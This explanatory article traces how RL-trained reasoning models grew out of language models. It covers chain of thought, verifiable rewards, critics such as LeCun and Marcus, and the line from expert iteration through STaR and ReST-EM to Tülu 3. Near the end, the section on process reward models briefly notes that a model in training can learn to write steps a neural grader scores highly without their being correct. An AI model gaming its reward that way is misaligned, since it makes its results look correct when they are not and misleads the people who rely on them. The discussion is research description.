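# Whether reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning are a new paradigm or a continuation of language models

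## What a reasoning model is and what "new paradigm" could mean

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long passage of intermediate text, its chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Developers usually train it to do this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the answers, and training makes the attempts that succeeded more likely. OpenAI released the first well-known example, o1, in September 2024, and the other leading companies followed. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether reasoning models are a new kind of AI or the old kind trained further. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calls them "a new paradigm of large language models", which fits both views.

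### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Engineers call this kind of model autoregressive. Because the draw is random, the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong answer on the next.

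The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers gradually adjust the network's parameters on a very large body of text so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The result of pretraining is a base model, which only continues documents. Given an exam question, it may continue with the answer or with the next question on the exam.

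To make a chat assistant, developers conventionally add two more stages, which the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025). They first train the model on good answers that people wrote. Then they have people rank several of the model's answers, train a second network (a reward model) to predict the rankings, and train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

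Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers, and they produce each new token with one pass through the stack. OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, according to the survey *LLMs4All* (2025), so it does 36 layers of computation for each token, whether that token is a comma or the result of a long sum. A person doing the sum mentally would keep the partial results in memory. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, argued in a talk published in his newsletter Interconnects in early 2025 that a language model has no explicit place to store them but can use the text it writes instead. This works because the model treats its own output exactly like its input, as Breunig (2025) explains in *What exactly are “reasoning” and “thinking” models?*, so a partial result it has written becomes part of the prompt for everything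 that follows.

### One arithmetic problem, three outputs

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple problem to show what a chain of thought does: a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more, so how many does it have? When the prompt included a similar problem followed by only its answer, the model gave only an answer, 27, which is wrong. When the prompt also showed the working for the similar problem, the same model, without any retraining, wrote out its own working (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9) and got the correct answer, 9.

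Written reasoning helps only if it comes before the answer. When Wei and colleagues asked for the reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. They also had the model write a row of dots instead of reasoning, which gave it extra passes through its layers but recorded no intermediate results, and that did not help either. So, at least for the models of 2022, the gain came from the content of the steps.

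A reasoning model needs no worked example. Given only the apple problem, it would typically write out the subtraction and addition, check whether "used" means that the 20 apples are gone, conclude that it does, and perhaps redo the sum another way before stating the answer, 9. This can be excessive on easy questions. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, used 901 tokens to add 2 and 3, although it had the answer after 39. It produced 13 solutions, including a check by subtraction and conversions into binary and Roman numerals.

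Chat products usually hide this text or show a summary of it, which makes it seem more exotic than it is. In *What Is Reasoning* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher says the traces "really are just text". The model emits one special token to open the scratch work and another to open the final answer, and ordinary software routes the two parts to different places. Users can switch off the scratch work in many recent models, including Qwen3.8 27B. Willison (2026) had that model add pairs of numbers of up to 13 digits and give the sum in words. With the same parameters, it got 1,195 of 5,070 sums right with reasoning off and 167 of 169 with reasoning on.

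### Reinforcement learning in its plainest form

Reinforcement learning needs a policy, a reward and an update. The policy chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model, and its actions are the tokens it chooses. The reward is a number that measures how well an attempt went. The update changes the model's parameters to make high-reward attempts more probable.

In his course, Lambert uses the example of adding up all the prime numbers below 20 (*The Rise of Reasoning Models*, 2026). The correct sum is 77, and a short program can compare the model's final answer with it, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. If the model makes eight complete attempts, called rollouts, and two end in 77, the average reward is 0.25. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the expected reward, here taken to be the average, so it is 0.75 for the two successes and -0.25 for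 the six failures. The update then raises the probability of every token in the successful rollouts and lowers it for every token in the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Two features of this procedure matter to the dispute. The program checks only the final answer, so nobody tells the model how to reason. A habit like double-checking a sum gets reinforced if rollouts that contain it reach the right answer more often. Also, if all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the training can only reinforce successes that the model already produces occasionally.

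Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The verifier that does the checking may be an answer key, a set of tests for a computer program, or a proof checker. The reward comes from this check of correctness rather than from a network trained on people's preferences, as in RLHF.

### Four questions inside "new paradigm"

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, shows how slippery the phrase is. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the foundation's staff called o1 a paradigm shift, from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning, and in the same sentence denied that it departed from the broader paradigm of fitting a curve to data. There is no contradiction in that, because "new paradigm" can mean at least four things:

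- The architecture is new.
- The training objective is new.
- There is a new way to turn computation into performance.
- The models can do things that language models could not.

**Architecture** is the easiest of the four to check, because anyone can download some of the models and inspect them. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3-Base, a transformer, and R1 still generates one token at a time. The gpt-oss models are also autoregressive transformers. Outsiders cannot inspect o1 or its successor o3, but the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described them as still "just" large language models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*.

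A week after o1 came out, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, supposed that it had a new, unknown architecture, perhaps with a procedure that tried several chains of thought and selected one. This was a fair guess, since OpenAI had disclosed so little. R1 later showed that a reasoning model needs neither. Architectures are still changing. For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano combines transformer layers with another type of layer, called Mamba. But Lambert attributes much of the recent work on architecture to the aim of processing long texts more efficiently.

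**Training objective.** In pretraining, developers maximize the log-probability of text that already exists:

Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it)

In reinforcement learning they maximize the expected reward of text that the model writes itself:

E[r(y)], where y is a rollout drawn from the model

These are different objectives, so it is simply false that a reasoning model has only ever learned to predict the next token of a document. But in its simplest version the second objective leads to this update:

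change in parameters ∝ A(y) × ∇ log p(y)

Here A(y) is the advantage of the rollout, and ∇ log p(y) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make its text more probable. Pretraining also moves the parameters in the direction that makes its training text more probable. Reinforcement learning instead uses text the model itself generated, and gives successes more weight and failures negative weight. People can cite the shared gradient as evidence of continuity, or the change in the source of the text as evidence of a break.

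Reinforcement learning was also not new to language models in 2024. RLHF already used it, and Lambert tells students that the algorithms are the same. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) thought the resemblance was superficial, because they regarded RLHF as a fine-tuning stage that does not change how a model arrives at its answers and believed that o1's training did more. Lambert himself, in the Interconnects talk, thought OpenAI had used so much reinforcement learning that he would not call it post-training, the usual name for everything after pretraining. The mathematics is public, but people disagree about whether a different reward and a much larger scale make the training something different.

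Before o1, developers improved performance mostly by using more computation in pretraining. With reasoning models, they could also train longer with reinforcement learning or have the model generate more tokens per answer. Computation used while answering is called test-time compute. For example, Willison asked Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At one effort setting, the model used 5,311 tokens and the request cost 3.99 cents. At the next setting up, it used 31,477 tokens, cost 23.61 cents and produced a clearly better drawing. Ronacher notes that the effort setting in gpt-oss is just a line of text in the model's instructions, and that training has taught the model to write more or less in response.

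Using more computation at test time is older than reasoning models, although ARC Prize considered it the big new story about o1. One can ask an ordinary model the same question many times and take the majority answer, or have a program pick out the attempts that pass a test. ARC Prize noted that sampling thousands of programs from the older GPT-4o had produced a similar curve of accuracy against computation. Reasoning models added a way to use the computation within a single attempt, where a later step can correct an earlier one. This is known to work on many problems, but how far it scales and whether it should be called search are disputed.

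The deepest disagreement is about abilities, and it is partly about what "can" means. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and the reasoning model made from it solves the problem every time. A user would find the base model useless for this problem and the reasoning model reliable. Yet the base model could already write the solution, and training may only have made it more likely, which researchers call sharpening. A new ability in the strict sense would be the ability to produce a solution that the base model would practically never produce, however often anyone sampled it.

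DeepSeek's own researchers leaned towards the modest reading, concluding that pretrained models already hold "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" and that reinforcement learning unlocks it. In 2026 Lambert still listed this as an open question for his students. He also reports that this kind of training seems to have become practical only with base models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that a good deal of what it needs comes from pretraining. This evidence doesn't settle what many rounds of training can build from small successes, with each round starting from a slightly better model.

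### Why the label matters

People have argued about these questions for two years because the label determines whose earlier predictions the gains count for or against.

If o1 is a language model and plans better than its predecessors, critics who said that language models cannot plan have to explain why. They can avoid revising their claim by calling o1 a "large reasoning model", a different kind of system. In February 2025 the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, accused critics of doing this and called the change of terminology unacceptable. The accusation is not always fair, since OpenAI itself had presented o1 as a fresh start and reset its model numbering to 1.

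Proponents of language models can also choose the label that suits them. If they call reasoning models a continuation, they can count every gain as a success for language models. Even those who predicted that larger models and more text would be enough can then claim the gains, though that prediction did less well. In April 2025 Raschka took the muted reception of GPT-4.5 and Llama 4, two large models without reasoning training, as a sign that scaling up size and data alone was nearing its limits.

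Whether an old critique of language models applies to reasoning models depends on which property of language models it relied on. The argument that no system can reason if it produces one token after another applies to R1 as much as to any earlier model, and R1's results count as evidence against it. The argument that a network cannot reason because it has only learned to imitate text does not apply to R1, which also learned from whether its answers were right. The argument that a model cannot work out a long sum in a single pass through its layers may be correct, but reasoning models get around this limit by making many passes and writing down the partial results.

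## What critics said of language models before September 2024

Before o1, critics gave several reasons for doubting that language models could reason. Some objected to how the models produce text, and others to what they learn from. Few objected to neural networks themselves. Several also proposed remedies, which can be compared with what the companies later built.

### Errors that compound

The best-known argument came from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with two other pioneers of neural networks and was then chief AI scientist at Meta. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer out of the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

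P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 1% chance (e = 0.01) of making an answer wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and an answer of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. LeCun (2023) used this argument in a talk at MIT. LeCun (2024) repeated it in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, calling the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In posts preserved on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he granted that training can lower e. But halving e only doubles the length of answer a model can give at the same accuracy. To get 90% of its 10,000-token answers right, a model would need an e of about 1 in 95,000.

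The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later token repairs an earlier one. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in March 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that by September 2025 his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors".

In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, which can help or hurt a model. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most of the risk of error lies in a few key tokens, while grammar and context nearly determine the others. If a 500-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the rest are safe, the answer is right 82% of the time. But one error can make the next more likely. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), models predicted the last digit of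 an answer more accurately when given the correct earlier digits. One possible reason is that a model trained to continue text makes more errors when the text it is continuing already contains some.

Whether models can repair their errors matters more. LeCun's slide cites *Faith and Fate* (2023), which contains a version of the argument that allows for repair. Let ε be the probability that a reasoning step goes wrong, and let c be an upper limit on the probability that a step taken from a wrong state lands back on the right result. As the number of steps grows, the probability of a correct answer tends to at most:

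c / (c + ε)

If c is zero, the limit is zero, as in LeCun's formula. But if ε is 0.01 and c is 0.09, the limit is 90%, however long the chain. *Faith and Fate* treats recovery as a matter of luck, which would keep c small. A model that checked its work and went back would have a larger c, so the limit depends heavily on whether training can teach this. Some theorists still assume that models can't recover, as in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), where later tokens never undo an error.

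LeCun objected to generating answers one token at a time, but not to learning from raw text, which he had promoted for years. He proposed a system that would work out its answer in an abstract representation, improve it by optimization, and only then turn it into words. He expected such systems to look very different from autoregressive models. He also thought that generating many answers and selecting the best was incredibly wasteful, and he wanted developers to use as little reinforcement learning as possible.

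Reasoning models go against two of these points because they still generate one token at a time and depend on reinforcement learning. If LeCun's argument is right, their accuracy should collapse as their chains of thought grow to thousands of tokens. However, an attendee's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), list a chain of thought among the additions that could solve the problem. LeCun's slides make no such exception, and they are probably the better guide to his view because they are his own words.

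### A fixed amount of computation per token

LeCun also objected that because a model has a fixed number of layers, it cannot spend more computation per token on a hard question than on an easy one, whereas people take longer over hard questions.

Complexity theorists have made this limit precise. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) summarizes their results, which show that a transformer without a chain of thought can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when they are allowed to get much wider for longer inputs and to contain gates that take a majority vote. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. The obvious method is to follow one link after another, but the path can get longer as the network grows, while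 the transformer's number of layers stays the same. A common conjecture is that TC⁰ circuits cannot solve this problem in general.

A chain of thought removes the limit set by a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates. Each token records the output of a gate, and the next pass starts from that record and can use every layer again. Suppose someone shuffles five cups hundreds of times and asks where each one ended up. A model with a fixed number of layers probably can't follow every shuffle in one pass, but it can write down the arrangement after each shuffle and work from the last one.

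The number of steps in a chain of thought also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain adds fairly little to what a transformer can compute if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and much more if it grows in proportion to the input's length. If the chain can be any length, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

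These proofs show that some setting of the parameters would solve such problems, but not whether training would find it. In October 2023, eleven months before o1, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* included this caveat and suggested studying whether reinforcement learning might help models use their chains of thought better. The limit applied to answering in a single pass, and the theorists who described it also found that a chain of thought could get around it. If they were right, reasoning models should gain most on problems that require many steps in sequence.

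This is hard to reconcile with the compounding-error argument. A longer chain gives a model more computation, but in LeCun's formula each extra token lowers the probability of a correct answer. If e is 0.01, a chain of 10,000 tokens would almost never be correct. So if long chains help on hard problems, the models must make very few errors or recover from those they make.

### Interpolation between training examples

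In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) criticized neural networks in general. He argued that they generalize to cases between their training examples (interpolation) but fail to generalize to cases outside them (extrapolation).

Marcus's simplest evidence was an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, and then tested them on odd ones. They copied some new even numbers correctly but turned 15 into 14. Every number in training had ended in 0, and the networks ended their outputs in 0 too. Marcus thought the much larger networks of 2018 had the same weakness, including those trained with reinforcement learning. He cited a system that had learned the video game Breakout but failed after small changes, such as a paddle at a different height. He also thought artificially broadening the training data would help less with language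 than with images.

*Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) replied that the test with odd numbers was surprisingly easy to solve. It also reported a deeper objection by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who argued that no method extrapolates, and that what looks like extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes the old and new cases similar.

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus wrote that the "scaling laws" by which language models improve with more data were only observations and might stop holding. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. He proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, in which explicit rules operate on variables, as in algebra or ordinary software. He pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each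 time it is played, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best neural-network entry by a score of 3 to 1.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who wrote the neural-network library Keras, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He worried that high scores on familiar tasks are a poor measure of this efficiency, because developers can raise a system's skill with enough training data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes him distinguishing intelligence, "which is a process", from skill, which is its output. To measure intelligence rather than skill, Chollet proposed ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. He suggested a possible approach called program synthesis, a search for a short program that turns each example's input into its output.

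The interpolation critique is hard to test fairly because people disagree about what interpolation is. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares two definitions. Under the first, a model interpolates only if the new input lies inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains every example. With data as complex as text or images, nearly every new input falls outside this region, so models almost always extrapolate. Under Chollet's definition, a model interpolates if the input lies on the latent manifold, roughly the underlying pattern the model has learned from the data. This is closer to what the critics meant, but nobody can inspect the manifold beforehand, so a critic can explain any success by saying the problem must have been on it.

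The critique can be tested only if someone defines in advance what counts as a new kind of problem, as Marcus did with odd numbers and Chollet did with ARC. If the critique is right, models should do well on familiar kinds of problem and fail on new ones, even those that are easy for people. It is harder to judge what is new to a reasoning model, because reinforcement learning also trains it on its own successful attempts.

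### Traces of next-word prediction

McCoy, Yao and colleagues made a more modest claim in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) and tested it in more detail. They expected that training a system to predict the next word of Internet text would affect its behavior even on tasks where the probability of the text is irrelevant.

One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. The procedure is the same whatever the message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a natural sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When the task was to reverse the order of words, accuracy fell from 97% to 53%. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

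P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor on the right would be zero for every wrong answer, however natural the answer sounded. Because the model has not learned it perfectly, the second factor biases it towards likely text. For example, given a message in a rarer cipher that decoded to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

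How common a task was also affected accuracy. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31.

McCoy and colleagues criticized the training objective, next-word prediction, and offered no remedy. They claimed only that some cases are harder for language models than others, not that models were incapable of these tasks. They used plain prompts and acknowledged that asking for step-by-step reasoning can raise accuracy substantially. A reasoning model that decodes most ciphers would therefore not refute them. To do that, it would have to be equally accurate on probable and improbable answers, on a task where it still makes mistakes. Their approach also leaves room for reinforcement learning to matter. They set aside the later stages of training because next-word prediction took up much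 more of the process, and this reason gets weaker as the later stages grow.

### Plans from memory

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that autoregressive language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves. In their view, the models retrieve something that resembles a plan from their training data. In tests across several planning domains, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal.

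The critics' best evidence comes from Blocksworld, a planning task about rearranging stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld, a version that disguises the names of the actions and objects. A conventional planning program does equally well on both. With no worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems but only one of the disguised ones. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of the ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones. These results are strong evidence that the models relied on familiar words, but weaker evidence that they did nothing but retrieve, since people would probably find the disguised version harder too.

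The models could not reliably check their work either. Kambhampati's group asked GPT-4 to color graphs so that no two connected points shared a color, and then to criticize its own solutions. Self-criticism made the results worse, because the model failed to recognize correct colorings and replaced them with wrong ones. Chain-of-thought prompting did little to improve planning.

Kambhampati and colleagues also used the fixed-computation argument, writing that a system that takes constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". They expected the objection that a chain of thought gives a model more time, and replied in a footnote that step-by-step prompts or training data change the nature of the original prompt or training. They could therefore treat a model trained on long chains of thought as a different case.

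Kambhampati and colleagues proposed pairing the model with an external verifier, a program that checks each plan and returns the errors for another attempt. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, accuracy rose to 82% on Blocksworld but only to about 10% on the disguised version, where the model rarely proposed a plausible plan. Their argument implied that a language model working alone would keep failing on disguised problems and be unable to correct itself. They also rejected the idea that a model could improve by training on plans it had both generated and criticized, but they expected plans that had passed an external verifier to make better training data.

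## Training models on their own correct solutions, 2017 to 2024

In 2024, Kambhampati and his colleagues wrote that they expected that plans approved by an external verifier would make good training data. Researchers had by then been training language models on the models' own checked solutions for about two years, an idea that came from programs that play board games.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced a method called expert iteration and tried it on Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite edges. Their program has two parts. A neural network, the apprentice, picks moves quickly without looking ahead. A tree search, the expert, simulates thousands of continuations before it picks a move, so it is slower but plays better. Each round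 of training has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert analyzes each position and records how often its simulations tried each move. Promising moves get more simulations.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict those frequencies.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice to decide which moves to simulate, which makes its next analysis better.

After training on a plain search, the apprentice played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it without looking ahead. When the search used the apprentice as a guide, it won 97% of its games against the plain version. Doubling the number of simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%. The final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion, when both ran 10,000 iterations per move.

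DeepMind had independently developed the same scheme for Go. It then extended it to chess and the Japanese game shogi in AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. For each position, AlphaZero's network computes a probability p(a) for every move a and a prediction v of the game's result. Training minimizes

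(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), π(a) is the probability that the tree search gave to the move, and the last term keeps the parameters θ small. The network therefore learns from the search which moves deserve attention, and from finished games which positions are good. AlphaZero began with random play and knew only the rules. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, it won 28 games and drew 72, although it examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

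A language model needs to be able to solve some problems after pretraining before it can learn from its own correct solutions, because random tokens almost never form a correct solution to a mathematics problem. AlphaZero could start from random play because every finished game of chess has a result, however badly both sides played. AlphaZero is a poor guide to how much of a reasoning model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, since its network had no other source of ability.

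### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied the loop to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They had thousands of questions with answers but only about ten examples of written reasoning, which they called rationales. Their method needs no tree search:

1. Put the worked examples in the prompt and have the model write a rationale and an answer for every question.
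2. Keep the rationale if the answer is right.
3. If the answer is wrong, ask again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, and keep the new rationale if it reaches that answer.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, then go back to the first step with the resulting model.

One question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. If the model chooses "super market", a second prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct and asks the model to justify it. The hint is then deleted, so the training data look as if the model had worked out the answer unaided.

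This looks like ordinary fine-tuning, but it is also a simple form of reinforcement learning. Let p(y) be the probability that the model produces a rollout y, and let the reward r(y) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is

J = Σ p(y) r(y)

Training changes p but not r, so the gradient is Σ r(y) ∇p(y). Because ∇p(y) = p(y) ∇log p(y), this becomes

∇J = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y) = E[r(y) ∇log p(y)]

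The last expression is an average over the model's own rollouts, so developers can estimate it by sampling. A wrong rollout has r(y) = 0 and contributes nothing, while a correct one has r(y) = 1 and contributes ∇log p(y), the same as if it were a document in the training data. Discarding the wrong rollouts and fine-tuning on the correct ones therefore follows the policy gradient.

Zelikman and colleagues call STaR an approximation of policy-gradient reinforcement learning, partly because it uses the model's most probable output instead of a random sample and makes several updates on the same batch. Policy-gradient methods that use advantages subtract the average reward from each solution's reward. This keeps the average direction of the update the same but also lowers the probability of failed solutions.

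On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning to give answers without reasoning. With STaR, it scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. GPT-3, a model 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning to answer directly. The comparison shows that written reasoning can make up for a large difference in size on this test, but it doesn't show what GPT-3 would have scored with the same training.

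On addition, GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right when given examples in the prompt. One round of training with hints brought this to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right. A comparison model trained on 10,000 sums without written working got 76.3%. Without hints, the model generally did badly on sums of n digits until it was good at sums of n − 1. When the training later included longer numbers, the model also solved many sums with nine and ten digits, lengths it had never trained on. Reinforcing only successes can therefore take a model well beyond where it started. But the worked examples had already shown the column-by-column method for up to five digits, so the model learned to carry out this method reliably and did not have to invent it.

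Zelikman and colleagues also identified the method's main limit. The model learns nothing from problems it fails, so it stops improving once it stops solving new problems in its training set. The hints were meant to get around this, but they did little on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. STaR reached only 10.7% there, and rationales written with hints covered just 0.5% of the training problems. GPT-2, a smaller model, could not begin to improve this way even on addition.

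A correct answer can also come from bad reasoning. With five options, a guess is right about 20% of the time, and the filter keeps the reasoning that accompanies each correct guess. Some of the rationales it kept contained little more than a claim that the chosen option had the required property. Sampling more randomly, an obvious way to find solutions to harder problems, made correct answers with bad reasoning more common.

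### From answer keys to ordinary text

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) scaled up the loop at Google DeepMind with PaLM 2 models. They dropped the hints, which in early tests had produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning. They sampled 32 solutions for each competition problem in the MATH dataset and 64 for each programming problem, and kept at most ten correct ones per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data.

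They called the method ReST-EM, because it is a case of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The first step defines a target distribution over solutions:

q(y) ∝ r(y) p(y)

The target q is the model's own distribution p with the wrong solutions removed and the probabilities of the correct ones scaled up to sum to one. The second step trains the model to match q. A solution with zero probability under p also has zero probability under q, so the target contains no new solutions. Any new ability has to come from generalization, where training on solutions to some problems makes solutions to others more likely. The addition experiment suggests that this happens.

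Singh and colleagues found that the models learned more from their own solutions than from human ones, even with the same questions and only one solution per question. This may be because the model's solutions were closer to what it would normally write. The larger model gained slightly more than the smaller one. Repeating the loop also helped in mathematics, where the model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. On the programming problems, a second round made the results worse, probably because the model had begun to overfit a small training set.

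The ReST-EM paper also reports pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If training only made the model more consistent, this share should hardly change when k is large. ReST-EM raised it at every k tested, but the gain was usually largest at k = 1. Training therefore seems to have both made the model more consistent and extended the range of problems it could solve, with the gain in consistency being larger.

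All of this requires questions with known answers. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, removed that requirement by using ordinary web text. After every token, their model writes several short hidden thoughts. Each thought gets a reward according to how much it helps predict the text that really comes next:

reward = log p(next tokens | this thought) − log p(next tokens, averaged over the thoughts)

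Training then makes the helpful thoughts more likely. Since the thoughts are mostly a distraction at first, a second, small network sets how much weight each one gets in the final prediction. The base model was Mistral 7B, with 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, without any training on those tasks.

Quiet-STaR makes it hard to draw a sharp line between pretraining and reinforcement learning, because it uses reinforcement learning to get better at predicting the next tokens of existing text. It also takes a lot of compute, since the model has to write thoughts at every position in the text. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) later trained the model in stages, with the aim of making the thoughts unnecessary. Training for the reasoning models that followed o1 mostly went back to questions with checkable answers.

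### Grading the attempts

OpenAI had worked on grading solutions before STaR appeared. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) started from a worry much like LeCun's, that autoregressive models "have no mechanism to correct their own errors". They created GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on its solutions. A naive extrapolation from their results suggested that a model trained this way would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems.

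The researchers instead trained a second network to choose among many sampled solutions. They had the fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained the second network to predict these labels. Such a network is now called an outcome reward model. On a new problem, the model again wrote 100 solutions, and the second network picked the one it rated most likely to be right. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. But accuracy began to fall beyond 400 samples, apparently because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the second network rated highly.

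A label for a whole solution doesn't show the grader where the mistake is. For example, a solution might correctly derive 5x = 6x − 14 and then conclude that x = 7, in which case only the last line is wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label 800,000 individual steps in 75,000 solutions, and trained a process reward model to estimate the probability that each step is correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities, so a ten-step solution with a probability of 99% at every step would score about 90%. LeCun's formula uses the same arithmetic, but they used it to rank solutions and discard the weak ones.

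Lightman and colleagues used a process reward model to choose among many solutions sampled from a model based on GPT-4, which solved 78.2% of a set of 500 MATH problems this way. On recent science and mathematics exams that the model could not have seen in pretraining, the process reward model scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. These gains came from selecting among solutions, because the researchers deliberately did not train the model that wrote them with reinforcement learning. They called that training a natural next step.

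Process reward models looked like a promising source of rewards for that next step because they can identify which part of an attempt went wrong, but the labels were expensive. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a cheaper method that later became common, which is to sample many continuations from a given step and count how many reach the right answer. A deeper problem is that the grader is a neural network, so a model in training can learn to write steps that score well without being correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models bring this weakness back at the level of individual steps, after checking final answers with a program had removed it.

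Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used the simpler method in *Tülu 3* and gave it its now-common name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Tülu 3 is a family of open models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. RLVR was the last stage of its training, after fine-tuning on good answers and preference training on comparisons between answers from different language models. The checks compared the model's output with a known answer in mathematics or with a precise instruction about the output's form, and the reward was 0 or 1, as in STaR. Tülu 3 added a public recipe for using this reward in a general-purpose chat model.

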